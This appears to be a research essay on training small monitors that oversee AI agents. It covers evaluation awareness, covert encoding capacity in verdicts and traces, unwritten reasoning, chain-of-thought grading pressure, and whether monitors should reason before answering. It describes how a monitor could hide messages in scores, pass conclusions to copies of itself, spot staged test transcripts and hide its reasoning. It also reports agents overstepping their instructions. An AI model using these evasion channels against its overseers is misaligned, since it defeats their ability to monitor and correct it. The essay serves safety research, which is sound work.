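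To measure stated awareness, Heidari and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade Olmo's output on MASK prompts from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (Olmo changes its answer because it believes it is in a test). The main run used three randomly sampled answers to each of 1,000 prompts. A second run, made as a baseline for another experiment, used one answer per prompt, with no random sampling and a higher length limit. The table gives the share of answers graded above 0.

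| Version | 7B, main run | 7B, second run | 32B, main run | 32B, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| SFT | 3.7% | 4.2% | 3.4% | 3.8% |
| DPO | 2.5% | 4.1% | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| Think | 3.2% | 6.5% | 6.1% | 5.4% |

The rise at SFT appears in every column. After SFT, the main run shows little change except for a jump from 3.8% to 6.1% in the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. In the second run, the jump is clearer in the 7-billion-parameter model. If the answers in that run are treated as independent, this model's rise of 2.4 points slightly exceeds the 95% margin of error of about 2.0, while the larger model's rise of 1.3 points is within the margin. The reasoning stage probably adds something, but these runs don't establish how much or whether it depends on model size.

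The remarks are mostly faint. After SFT, nearly all the answers graded above 0 got a 1, which covers hints such as "The user might be testing consistency here." No more than about 0.3% of answers at any later stage got a 3. The results also depend heavily on how the grading instructions are worded. When the researchers switched to a looser scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5.4 found some awareness in 57% to 67% of answers from the post-SFT versions. They read 80 answers from Olmo and Qwen reasoning models that had scored 0 on the strict scale and 75 or more on the loose one. Only four explicitly mentioned evaluation. In most of the others, the model was working out how to play an assigned role, so the strict scale is more believable.

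### Why later stages can still change what a model writes

On other prompts, stated awareness in Olmo 3 was less stable after SFT. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) sampled eight answers to each of 444 safety-benchmark prompts, most of them harmful requests. At the end of pretraining, the model mentioned a possible test in about 1.2% of its reasoning traces. The rate was far higher during SFT, fell sharply after DPO and rose again during RL, by about half on average across the five benchmarks.

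The increase at SFT came from the example answers, which Olmo's developers took from DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model. On a set of safety prompts, 21% of DeepSeek-R1's answers voiced a suspicion of being tested, and Olmo learned to imitate these remarks. The fall at DPO is harder to explain. On the same prompts, 8% of the preferred answers and 1.6% of the rejected ones contained such remarks, so DPO should have made them more common. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggested that they became less common because the overall rate was low. A reader objected that DPO responds to the difference between preferred and rejected answers, not to the overall rate. This seems right, so the fall still lacks a good explanation.

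The effect of RL has better support. Olmo 3.1 has the same base model and training data as Olmo 3 but had about three more weeks of RL, and its rate of stated awareness is roughly double. The developers haven't released the model's outputs from RL, so outsiders can't check which ones earned the reward. Claude may follow a similar pattern. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which reported that stated awareness increased during training.

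### Probe and prose disagree about single prompts

In Olmo, both the probe and the written remarks indicate that SFT is the main step. On individual prompts, however, Heidari and colleagues found almost no connection between the strength of the model's internal signal and whether it remarked on being tested. Across the 1,000 MASK prompts, the rank correlation between probe score and grade stayed below 0.19 in size for every model and layer. In four of the six models, random directions reached larger correlations than the probe did.

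The correlations are low partly because the remarks are rare. If only 6% of answers contain one, even a probe that ranked exactly those answers first would reach a correlation of only about 0.41. The observed values are well below that, and rarity doesn't explain why random directions did as well.

A better explanation is that the two results measure different things. The AUROC shows that the probe can separate benchmark prompts from chat messages. The correlation is about differences within the benchmark, where every prompt is a test, so even a perfectly accurate probe might have little to distinguish. The probe may also measure something slightly different from what the model writes about. It captures the contrast between a user and an evaluator, while many of the remarks are about a fictional reporter or customer who might be testing the model's consistency.

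Habits of expression that the model learned in training also affect whether a remark appears, as the imitation of DeepSeek-R1 shows. Chance matters too, since three answers to one prompt can differ even though the prompt has only one probe score. When the activations are read seems to matter less, since reading them at the end of the answer did not improve the correlation.

The internal signal does somewhat influence the prose. Pushing the activations towards the evaluator side while the model was writing raised the average grade by up to about 0.7 points in the 7-billion-parameter Think model and about 0.2 in the larger one. A strong artificial push can therefore produce remarks that natural variation in the signal doesn't predict. For a monitor, a reasoning trace that doesn't mention the model's situation is poor evidence that the model doesn't represent it, and a strong probe reading is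 poor evidence that the model will reason about it.

### From broad training to a narrow monitor

The largest change in Olmo came between Base and SFT, and monitor training doesn't normally repeat that step. The step turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, reasons aloud and comments on what a user might want. Some of the increase in remarks about tests probably comes from that general change, which would fit the gains from instruction tuning that Nayan and colleagues found. Developers of monitors usually start with a model that has already been through this step, as *AutoMonitor-Bench* and Martin and Roger did with their Qwen3 models, so any awareness it brings is present before monitor training begins.

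Olmo's later training stages are a closer comparison to monitor fine-tuning, and the model, at 7 billion parameters, is about the right size for a monitor. These stages barely changed the internal direction, and they raised or lowered stated awareness by amounts that depended on the data and the prompts. But they covered many kinds of task, while a monitor's training covers one. That narrower training could limit the change or concentrate it on the topics that matter here.

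Unlike monitor training, the RL on o3 used long, hard tasks in which a correct guess about a hidden test could help the model earn the reward. In discussion of the post, one of the researchers said they had seen almost no metagaming on very simple coding problems or on single-turn questions about AI research, and suggested a rule of thumb of asking where thinking about feedback would have helped the model earn reward in training. A monitor that reads one transcript and gives one score has few such opportunities, because it has no grader to look for and no second attempt to plan.

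One exception that could matter is training on artificial transcripts, which developers often use because real sabotage is rare. If the bad transcripts look more staged than the harmless ones, a monitor can raise its accuracy by learning to spot staging. In the storage-bucket case, it might learn that an administrator role placed conveniently beside an innocent task is probably a plant. Training would then reward a skill close to evaluation awareness, even with single-token verdicts and a horizon of one. No one has shown that this happens, but a developer can check whether training makes the monitor better at telling artificial harmless transcripts from real harmless ones.

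Narrow training can change at least what a model reports about its situation. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) trained small adapters on a large model. The model labelled its own transcripts as tests much less often after SFT, but the rate rose again, on average, after at most 20 steps of RL on a single kind of task. The model was not a monitor, and the SFT data was designed to change its values and beliefs, so the result is only weak evidence about whether training on verdicts would raise or lower that rate.

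No published study appears to measure situational awareness before and after training a small monitor. Work on trained monitors concentrates on how well they detect misbehaviour and what they cost to run. *AutoMonitor-Bench* trained on 153,581 examples, enough that a side effect could have developed, and tested whether training on obvious misbehaviour improves detection of subtler forms. *Training deliberative monitors for black box scheming* compared a trained Qwen3.5-27B monitor with larger prompted models on detection and price.

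Until someone runs that study, any forecast has to rely on the results from o3 and Olmo. They suggest that a monitor's ability to tell tests from real use will change little, but that how readily it writes about tests could change noticeably if it trains on written reasoning. The forecast about ability is less secure, because it rests on one null result in a frontier model and on a probe that may not track ability.

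The 7-billion-parameter Olmo model would be convenient for testing it. A developer could train its SFT version as a monitor and repeat the measurements that Heidari and colleagues made. The developer could then compare any rise in stated awareness with the rise of about 3 points that they found across the whole step from text predictor to assistant.

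## What encoding ability consists of and how training affects it

A monitor that understood its own situation would still need somewhere to reason about what to do, and perhaps a way to pass its conclusions to another copy of itself. These needs involve four different abilities, which people often discuss under a single name.

Hidden messaging is using ordinary-looking text to pass on information the model already has. Illegible reasoning is working through a problem in text that a person can see is strange but can't follow. Concealed reasoning is working through one problem in text that seems to be about another. Unwritten reasoning takes place in the model's internal activations and produces no text.

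Only hidden messaging and concealed reasoning are strictly encoding abilities, because a reader of illegible text notices that something is wrong. Illegible text and planning without writing matter because they can substitute for encoding. For example, a model that can plan without writing does not need to disguise its plan in prose.

| Ability | Does the text do the reasoning? | Does the text look ordinary? | Can a verdict-only monitor use it? |
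|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden messaging | No | Yes | Barely |
| Illegible reasoning | Yes | No | No |
| Concealed reasoning | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unwritten reasoning | There is no text | There is no text | Yes |

*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) separates the three written abilities in this way and finds that concealed reasoning is much harder for models to learn than the other two. A monitor's ability to hide a message is therefore weak evidence that it can carry out concealed reasoning.

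A verdict-only monitor has no scratchpad, because it writes nothing it could read back before answering. The exception would be a system that feeds the monitor's earlier verdicts into its later prompts.

### How much an output can carry

An output chosen from N possibilities carries at most log₂ N bits of information. A yes-or-no verdict therefore carries at most 1 bit, an integer score from 1 to 10 at most about 3.3 bits, and an integer score from 0 to 100 at most about 6.7 bits. A trace of n tokens from a vocabulary of V tokens carries at most n × log₂ V bits. Qwen3 models have a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so the limit is about 17.2 bits per token, or about 5,200 bits for a trace of 300 tokens.

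Only gibberish could reach that last figure, because ordinary prose leaves a model much less choice. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) found that Qwen3-32B starts its reasoning with the word "Okay" with a probability of 99.89%, so the choice of that word carries only about 0.01 bits. Later tokens are less predictable. If we assume, purely for illustration, that they average 1 bit each, the trace could carry about 300 bits without departing from the model's usual style, which is still 45 times as much as the score.

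A verdict also carries less information in practice than its limit allows. If a monitor must keep flagging 1% of transcripts, each verdict carries only 0.08 bits on average, though that still adds up to about 8,000 bits over 100,000 transcripts a week. But any verdict the monitor changed to encode a message would be wrong, and enough wrong verdicts would show up in accuracy tests.

Scores have more unused capacity. Being on the correct side of the threshold takes up about 1 of the 6.7 bits, and a test of the final decisions doesn't check the rest. The same is true when a developer reads a one-token monitor's probability for "yes" as a fine-grained score. Rounding the score before anyone stores or forwards it removes most of this capacity, but the developer then can't set the threshold as finely.

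None of these limits applies to the harm that a bad verdict can do. One bit is enough to approve the administrator role.

### Reasoning that leaves no text

For each token, a language model performs many operations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure this limit as the longest chain of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, that a model can complete between one readable token and the next. If a calculation needs a longer chain, the model has to write part of it out as text.

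For the Gemma 3 model with one billion parameters, the chain is at most 4,370 + 8 × log₂ T operations long, where T is the number of tokens the model has read. This comes to 4,490 at the model's maximum length, compared with 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. The larger model has 27 times as many parameters but only about 2.6 times the depth, so choosing a small monitor limits unwritten reasoning less than its parameter count might suggest. Doubling the transcript length adds only eight operations to the smaller model's chain. These figures are upper bounds on arithmetic operations, and even a short step of what a person would call reasoning takes many of them.

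Fine-tuning doesn't raise this ceiling. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) define a version of the measure that a developer can calculate before training and that, by design, stays the same through ordinary SFT and RL. A LoRA adapter doesn't change it either, because the developer can merge the adapter's weights into the original ones. But training can change how much of the available depth the model uses. Sheffield and colleagues also warn that a model that imitates a deeper one may learn skills it could not have discovered by itself, which is a reason to record where a monitor's training traces came from.

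Small models seem to use little of their depth. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested this with questions about birth years. Every model scored at least 99.1% when the question took one step. When it took two, so that the model had to go through an intermediate person without writing that person's name, most models stayed near random guessing. Only those with eight billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%. Most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text came before the question, and a monitor reads far more than that. But the open models that developers turn into monitors have usually been trained on much more text, so they may do better.

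Frontier models can do considerably more. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares how models perform without a chain of thought (CoT, another name for the reasoning trace) with how long people need for the same tasks. According to the abstract, published by MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, GPT-5.5 without a CoT succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person just over three minutes. For the best models, this task length has doubled roughly every year for six years. Redwood Research regards these estimates as a lower bound, partly because being asked for a short answer may be unfamiliar to a model that normally reasons at length.

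This evidence supports Shlegeris's assumption that a weak model can't think a strategy through in one forward pass, at least for monitors of around eight billion parameters. It supports no stronger claim, because a monitor that had learned in training to approve a certain kind of edit would not need a plan when the edit appeared.

### When reasoning moves out of the trace

Training can shift a skill from written to unwritten reasoning. In *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning*, Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025) used RL to train models on school mathematics, common-sense questions and multiple-choice questions about code in Rust, OCaml and PHP. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right. During training, they measured the length of the reasoning traces, judged whether the reasoning was correct and complete, and also tested the models with reasoning switched off.

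The reasoning traces grew longer before accuracy improved, and for a while length and accuracy rose together. Then the traces shrank while accuracy held steady. By the end, the models did about as well without reasoning as with it. More of their answers were right than at the start, but fewer of their traces were correct and complete. Singh and colleagues conclude that written reasoning acts as scaffolding that a model needs while it learns a task but not afterward.

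The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The main curve pools several models and tasks, and the paper's two lists of models don't match. A trace also counted as complete only if it skipped no steps, so a model that had merely stopped writing out obvious steps would score worse. The result with reasoning switched off is stronger evidence, provided that the untrained models did clearly worse in the same condition. If they could already answer many of the questions without written reasoning, the models need not have internalised much during training. Singh and colleagues caution that a short trace doesn't prove that the model has internalised the task.

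A monitor trained by RL on verdicts is in much the same position as these models, because it practises one narrow task and is rewarded for correct answers. It could end up writing brief traces that contribute little to its scores. A person checking the monitor would then learn less from its traces, since OpenAI found in its tests of monitorability (how much a reader can learn about a model's behaviour from its trace) that longer traces are easier to monitor. A monitor trained on single-token verdicts practises judging without written reasoning from the first example. After this training, Martin and Roger's monitor also got better at judging with written reasoning, so the two ways of judging seem to draw partly on the same skill.

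The reasoning that a model learns to do outside its trace may be quite specific to the task it trained on. When Singh and colleagues tested each model on the tasks it had not trained on, its performance began to fall rapidly at about the point where its traces started to shrink. A monitor that has learned to judge a configuration file without written reasoning may therefore be no better at planning without it. A developer can check this by adding unrelated multi-step problems to the before-and-after test and switching reasoning off. Improvement on those problems would be worrying.

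### How well models control what they write

To hide anything in a trace, a model has to control its wording while it reasons. Current models do this badly. They often fail to follow simple instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word or writing in capitals, although they easily follow the same kind of instruction in their final answers.

Van Deventer and colleagues traced part of this weakness to the first word of the model's reasoning. Qwen3-32B's compliance score averaged 0.078 out of 1 over eight such instructions. The score rose to 0.254 when the researchers barred the model's two usual opening words, and to 0.490 when they also showed it examples of compliant reasoning. The model could often follow an instruction once it had started differently. Low scores on these tests are therefore less reassuring than they look, because a model could put something misleading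 in the middle of a trace without changing how it begins.

The effect could also distort a comparison of a monitor before and after fine-tuning. SFT on traces in a house style would probably replace the monitor's habitual opening, which might raise its control score even if its ability to conceal anything had not changed. Testing both versions with the same fixed opening would help to distinguish a change in ability from the effect of a new opening.

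Control over form is also not a single ability. Across twelve models, those that were good at leaving things out tended to be slightly worse at adding things or changing the style (average correlation −0.29). On a set of physics questions, the reasoning was easier for a reader to follow in models that were good at adding and restyling, and harder in models that were good at leaving things out. Twelve models are too few to be conclusive, and none of them was trying to deceive anyone. Still, skill at omission looks more relevant to a monitor than skill at writing in capitals, and averaging such skills into one score hides the difference.

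In Nishimura-Gasparian's fine-tuning experiment on four models, including Qwen3-8B, omission was among the skills that improved most. The Qwen models gained less than the others, and larger models started with more control over their reasoning traces. He suspects that training on 240 examples brought out an ability the models already had, since so little training is unlikely to have created one. Control can also increase without any known training for it. On the same kind of test, GPT-5 followed 2.6% of instructions, GPT-5.1 6.0% and GPT-5.2 15.4%, and OpenAI seemed unsure why. Nishimura-Gasparian has not shown that more control makes traces less informative.

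### Rewarding what the trace contains

RL that rewards only the verdict does not directly favor either of two traces that lead to the same verdict. Suppose the monitor correctly scores the storage-bucket transcript above 50 in two rollouts, and one trace adds that the administrator role looks planted. Both rollouts earn 1. If a grader also reads the traces and adds 0.5 for sticking to the evidence, the plain trace earns 1.5 and the candid one still earns 1. The average is 1.25, so training makes the plain trace more likely and the candid one less likely, although the two verdicts were equally good.

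The monitor can get the extra 0.5 by no longer suspecting a test or by suspecting one and leaving that suspicion out of the trace, and the grader can't distinguish the two. OpenAI avoids grading traces for this reason, and says it has shown that grading them can lead models to hide their reasoning.

The strength of this pressure depends on the task and on what the grader rewards. If the monitor has to write out a thought to reach the right verdict, omitting the thought lowers its accuracy, so the reward for the verdict discourages the omission. This check is absent when the monitor can reach the verdict without writing the thought. A reward for content is therefore most likely to separate the text from the reasoning on easy judgements and on those the monitor has already learned to make outside the trace. If the grader rewards the monitor for naming the edit that created the role, the two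 rewards may conflict little, because naming the edit also helps the monitor reach the verdict.

It is unclear how much of this pressure does damage. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded traces while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found no clear loss of monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly accepts this but identifies what the tests could have missed. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the rollouts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. If 0.1% of those had mentioned a misaligned goal and lost reward for it, only 15 rollouts in a million would have discouraged such mentions. The model might have learned to stop mentioning such goals while its overall monitorability score stayed the same. The reviewer also expects different features of a trace to change at different speeds,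 so an experiment on how confident the reasoning sounds is weak evidence about rare admissions.

Those figures don't transfer easily to a monitor. A monitor's RL run would be tiny compared with a frontier model's, but a developer who chose to grade traces would probably grade every rollout rather than 1.5% of them.

Leaving the traces ungraded doesn't fully protect them either. Redwood Research notes that rewarding a model's output can also change its reasoning, and considers it very plausible that this effect mattered more in OpenAI's models than the accidental grading did. The case against grading traces therefore depends on how the direct pressure from grading compares with this indirect pressure, whose size is unknown. A developer could measure both by training two copies of a monitor on the same verdict reward, grading the traces of only one, and then planting a hint in some transcripts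 to change the verdict. Comparing how often each copy's traces mention the hint with how often the untrained model's do would show how much each kind of training had reduced those mentions.

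## Verdicts alone or written reasoning

A developer can avoid grading a monitor's reasoning traces by having the monitor give only a verdict. The output format can differ between training and use. A monitor trained on bare verdicts can later reason in writing, and one trained on written reasoning can later answer with a single token.

### How one-token training works

Martin and Roger's single-token SFT relies on a mask. As the model reads the prompt, it predicts the next token at every position, and ordinary training on text would score all of these predictions. The mask removes every error from the average except the one on the label:

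loss = −Σ m(t) × log P(token t | earlier tokens) / Σ m(t)

Here m(t) is 1 for the label and 0 for every other token.

The mask also has a safety benefit. In the storage-bucket transcript, the agent reports that the bucket is ready but leaves out the administrator role. Without the mask, training would make the monitor better at writing misleading reports like this one, not just at judging them.

In use, the developer doesn't sample an answer but reads the probabilities of the two labels, "1" for misbehaviour and "0" for none, and computes

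score = P(1) / (P(1) + P(0))

If the monitor gives "1" a probability of 0.54 and "0" a probability of 0.36, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens, the score is 0.60. The score can take almost any value between 0 and 1, so the developer can place the threshold precisely.

Although the correction starts from one token, it affects much more of the model. The probability of "1" depends on how the model processed the whole transcript, and Martin and Roger's adapter changes every layer involved in that processing. The model uses the same changed weights when it later writes a paragraph. One-token training therefore restricts what the monitor practises, but it can also change the monitor's longer answers.

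### What a monitor learns from verdicts

Martin and Roger trained Qwen3 models with 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters. Two of their datasets each held 50,000 synthetic conversations, labelled by whether the user wanted help with a cyberattack or with chemical weapons. Another held 4,000 agent transcripts from four simulated settings, two for training and two for testing. In the bad transcripts, the agent did its coding task and also a side task nobody had requested.

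Training on only the cyberattack conversations improved performance on unseen agent transcripts 75% as much as training on agent transcripts did. In other tests, rewording the question or asking for "yes" or "no" instead of "1" or "0" did not change accuracy. The model had evidently learned to make a judgement, not just when to print a particular digit.

When the model reasoned in writing, training raised its AUROC from 0.84 to 0.94, for two reasons. Martin and Roger had the model judge each agent transcript eight times. Before training, it mentioned a given side task in only some of its attempts, but afterwards it did so in nearly all of them. It also became more likely to give a high suspicion score once it had mentioned the side task. Scores for harmless transcripts rose slightly but stayed well below the threshold.

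Summaries also show that noticing a side task and judging it suspicious are separate skills. A model trained on agent transcripts mentioned side tasks more often in its summaries and more often called them suspicious. A model trained on cyberattack conversations was also more likely to call them suspicious, but it mentioned them no more often than before. The agent transcripts, which were more closely related data, taught both skills, while the cyberattack conversations mainly taught judgment.

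One reading of these results is that verdict-only training limits what a monitor writes but not what it learns, so a developer can't assume that a monitor's reasoning is unchanged just because no one trained it. Skill can also move from written reasoning to verdicts given without it. Martin and Roger had a model label transcripts after written reasoning, trained it to give those labels in one token, and repeated the cycle five times. Without any true labels, it came close to the accuracy of a model trained on them. This is a drawback for a developer worried about unwritten reasoning, because the model learns to reach in one step a conclusion that it used to work out in text that people could read.

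The gain may instead have been narrow, since the model's scores on general knowledge and instruction-following stayed flat even after 42,000 cyberattack examples. An Anthropic experiment on lie detection found a similar limit. The researchers got open models to lie in 12 settings, then fine-tuned the same models to answer whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but reached only about 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. Even the improvement in written reasoning may depend on the model, since Martin and Roger found only small and inconsistent gains in preliminary tests on GPT-OSS-20B, which always reasons before it answers.

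Both readings can be true. Sahoo and colleagues' argument would need verdict training to improve reasoning in general, and the flat benchmark scores are evidence against that. However, neither benchmark tests situational awareness.

Training could still increase a monitor's awareness in a narrower way. A monitor that becomes more consistent at noticing actions that don't fit the request might also become more consistent at noticing that a transcript looks staged. A developer could check this with the test of eight attempts per transcript, by counting how many of the eight mention staging before and after training.

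### Accuracy and recall can move in opposite directions

On chat moderation, written reasoning seems to make a monitor less accurate where accuracy matters most, so a developer has less reason to accept the risks of letting it write. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to detect unsafe prompts and responses and tested it on nine datasets. They compared the model's direct answers with those it gave after writing out its reasoning. In both cases, the score was the probability of the token for "unsafe".

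| Measure | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the default threshold | 76.9% | 80.6% |
| AUROC | 0.884 | 0.855 |
| Recall at 5% FPR | 62.6% | 46.0% |
| Recall at 1% FPR | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| Recall at 0.1% FPR | 19.8% | 3.7% |

Reasoning raised accuracy by almost 4 points but cut recall at a 1% false positive rate by about two-thirds. Some of the accuracy gain probably comes from a better-placed threshold. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, the model without reasoning ranked the examples better (an AUROC of 0.950 against 0.921) but had far lower accuracy (66.6% against 81.4%). This means its threshold was badly placed, which a developer can fix without adding reasoning.

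Chegini and colleagues trained on GuardReasoner, a public collection of labelled conversations in which every example includes a reasoning trace. They therefore compared two ways of using a model trained on traces, and their result doesn't show how a monitor trained only on verdicts would compare with one trained on traces.

Na (2026) made that second comparison in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, training copies of Llama-3.2-1B on the same GuardReasoner conversations, some with the traces and some with only the labels. Their average F1 scores, which combine recall with the share of flags that are correct, were 81.35 with traces and 81.42 without. Training on traces did not improve average performance for a model of this size.

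### An illustration with 10,000 transcripts

Suppose a monitor reads 10,000 transcripts, 10 of them bad, and has the error rates that Chegini and colleagues measured. This is only an illustration, because those rates come from chat moderation and could be quite different for agent transcripts.

| FPR | False alarms | Bad transcripts caught without reasoning | Bad transcripts caught with reasoning |
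|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 1% | 100 | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| 5% | 500 | 6.3 | 4.6 |

At a 1% FPR, reviewers would read about 26 flagged transcripts for each real case caught if the monitor answered directly, and about 73 if it reasoned first. If catches are independent, the chance of missing all ten bad transcripts is 0.6% without reasoning and about 23% with it.

At its default threshold, the reasoning monitor catches more of the ten bad transcripts, between seven and eight, but its FPR of 15.3% means about 1,530 false alarms. Accuracy is a poor guide with so few bad transcripts, because a monitor that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time, compared with about 85% for the reasoning monitor at this threshold.

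### Why confident reasoning costs recall

After reasoning, most of the model's scores fell below 0.1 or above 0.9, and many of its mistakes were among them. When it answered directly, its mistakes tended to get less extreme scores. Extreme scores do harm only when a wrongly flagged transcript scores as high as a rightly flagged one. If every score moved towards 0 or 1 but the order stayed the same, the developer could move the threshold and lose nothing.

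A rough calculation shows how large this effect can be. At the default threshold, the reasoning model flagged 15.3% of safe items and 76.9% of unsafe ones. If the scores of flagged items carried no information about which were unsafe, lowering the FPR to 1% would mean keeping a random one in 15.3 flags, and recall would fall to 76.9% / 15.3, or about 5%. Actual recall was 13.8%, so the scores carried some information, but not much.

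Chegini and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each token and asked for a verdict, to see where the confidence came from. In one example, the model gave a harmless prompt a 9% chance of being unsafe at the start and 99% by the end. The average probability across all the false positives rose steadily as the reasoning went on. Some of this rise follows from how they chose the examples, since a false positive has to end above 50%. But these ended close to certainty, well above that threshold.

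A likely explanation is that the final score mostly reflects the conclusion the trace has reached. Once the monitor has written that the administrator role is an attempted backdoor, "1" is almost certain to follow, whether the evidence was strong or weak. Training on traces may strengthen this effect, because every trace in the training data reaches a conclusion that matches its label. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B had a recall at 1% FPR of 29.5% with reasoning and 31.8% without. Most of the gap therefore appeared during fine-tuning, which fits this explanation.

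*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) found similar overconfidence in another guard trained to reason, a three-billion-parameter model that checks text and images. Nearly all of its scores (99.8%) were almost exactly 0 or 1, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall at a 1% false positive rate.

Asking the monitor to write down its confidence doesn't solve the problem. Chegini and colleagues tried this with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model they had not fine-tuned. With reasoning, recall at a 1% FPR averaged 16.8% using token probabilities and 15.5% using written scores, and on several datasets recall with written scores was zero. Written scores cluster on a few values, so a small change in the threshold can add or remove many flags. Martin and Roger's monitor also wrote its score when it reasoned, and its recall at a 1% FPR can't be inferred from its AUROC of 0.94.

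Telling the model to flag only when it was, say, 90% certain helped more, raising QwQ-32B's recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% on one dataset, although direct answers remained better overall. Averaging the scores from several rollouts might also help, because a doubtful case should produce some high scores and some low ones. Martin and Roger found that this improved their reasoning monitor, though they did not test it at low false positive rates.

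### Where reasoning is worth its cost

Chat moderation may suit direct answers unusually well, because the harmful words are usually in the text itself. Na suggests that reasoning should help more when a decision depends on several steps or on rules that combine. Spotting the administrator role is closer to that kind of decision, because it involves comparing a request, an edit and a report. Martin and Roger found that their models judged agent transcripts better with reasoning than without it.

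The hallucination tests of Chegini and colleagues support the same conclusion. These tests also involve a comparison, since the model had to decide whether a source text supported an answer. On average, direct answers still gave better recall at a 1% FPR. But on questions about COVID-19 research, QwQ-32B's recall was 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without. The model rarely raised a false alarm on this dataset even at its default threshold, so it made few confident mistakes that could lower its recall at a 1% FPR.

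The best evidence on agents comes from Claude Code, where Anthropic tested a classifier's one-token first stage alone and then together with its reasoning stage. Adding the reasoning stage lowered the false positive rate on real traffic from 8.5% to 0.4%, and lowered recall from about 93% to 83% on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. Dropping the same share of flags at random would have lowered recall to about 4%, so the reasoning was effective at separating good actions from bad ones. However, the classifier is a large general model that Anthropic prompts with detailed rules, and a small fine-tuned monitor may not reason as well.

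### Combining both formats

Chegini and colleagues also gave each item a score both ways and took the average:

combined score = ½ × (score without reasoning) + ½ × (score with reasoning)

Suppose two transcripts both score 0.99 after the monitor reasons, but its direct scores are 0.70 for one and 0.20 for the other. Averaging each transcript's two scores gives 0.845 and 0.595, so the direct scores separate two transcripts that scored the same after reasoning.

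On the COVID-19 questions, the combination raised QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% FPR to 79.2%, higher than either format alone. The benefit was much smaller for small models on safety data. Without fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B's recall was 31.9% with the combination and 31.8% with direct answers alone. For a 7B Qwen model, the figures were 34.3% and 33.5%. Chegini and colleagues did not report a combined score for their fine-tuned safety model, where the gap between formats was widest.

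Averaging also requires the monitor to write a trace for every transcript. Claude Code's two stages keep much of the benefit while producing far less text. At Claude Code's first-stage FPR of 8.5%, a two-stage monitor would write about 850 traces for the 10,000 transcripts in the illustration. A monitor with well-calibrated scores could instead reason only about cases where its confidence is low. When Na let a label-only guard abstain on the half of its cases where it was least confident, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%.

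### What a trace is worth to the people who check it

A monitor that outputs only a verdict gives people little to check. *ConsisGuard* (2026) criticizes label-only guards for this, but also notes that written rationales can be invented after the decision or have little connection to it. A person who reads a persuasive rationale may therefore learn why a transcript could be bad without learning why the monitor flagged it.

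Na's evidence suggests that many traces are justifications of this kind. When he had a reasoning guard write several traces for the same input, the majority verdict changed in only about 5% of cases. A simple classifier reading the guard's internal state was also about as confident early in the trace as at the end. The stable verdicts are the weaker evidence, because people who work through the same sum usually get the same answer even though they need the working to reach it. The internal readings are stronger evidence, but they are hard to reconcile with the sharp rise in confidence that Chegini and colleagues saw in false positives. The two studies used different models, and Chegini and colleagues looked only at mistakes, where reasoning may have more influence.

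Even an honest trace may not help people much. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters who saw a model's judgement with its evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided raters whenever the model was wrong. The explanation made them more likely to accept the judgement whether or not it was correct. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checking the work of a computer-using agent missed small but important errors in its step-by-step record. A better display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

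People also get tired of checking. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approved 93% of the requests they saw and gradually stopped paying close attention. A developer might have another model read the traces instead, but *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found a different weakness in AI overseers. Over 4,551 judgements on compliance tasks, elaborate accounts of how someone had done the work made some overseers confidently reject correct work, although the accounts did not make overseers miss errors.

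Traces seem more useful to developers who are trying to improve a monitor. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its classifier had allowed, it found that the classifier had usually detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history. The verdict alone would not have revealed this error. Developers can do this kind of analysis with traces from a few hundred test cases, so the monitor doesn't need to write one for every transcript in deployment.

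Written reasoning has these benefits, but it also gives the monitor more room for hidden messages and private reasoning. How much this matters depends on who reads the trace. If the developer deletes the trace after the verdict, the monitor can use it as a scratchpad but not to send a message. But Claude Code sends the reason for a refusal back to the agent so that the agent can try something safer. A small monitor set up this way would send free text directly to the system it is supposed to watch.

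A short structured report would preserve much of what people need. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) had monitors give a category of misbehaviour, an exact quotation or step number as evidence, and a brief rationale. It kept only reports whose quotations matched the original text exactly for its training data, a condition that a program can check. A developer concerned about hidden messages could also drop the rationale. In the storage-bucket case, the monitor would then return "unrequested access" and the number of the step that created the role. With eight categories and a hundred steps, such a report carries less than 10 bits, but it still lets a person go straight to that step and judge it.

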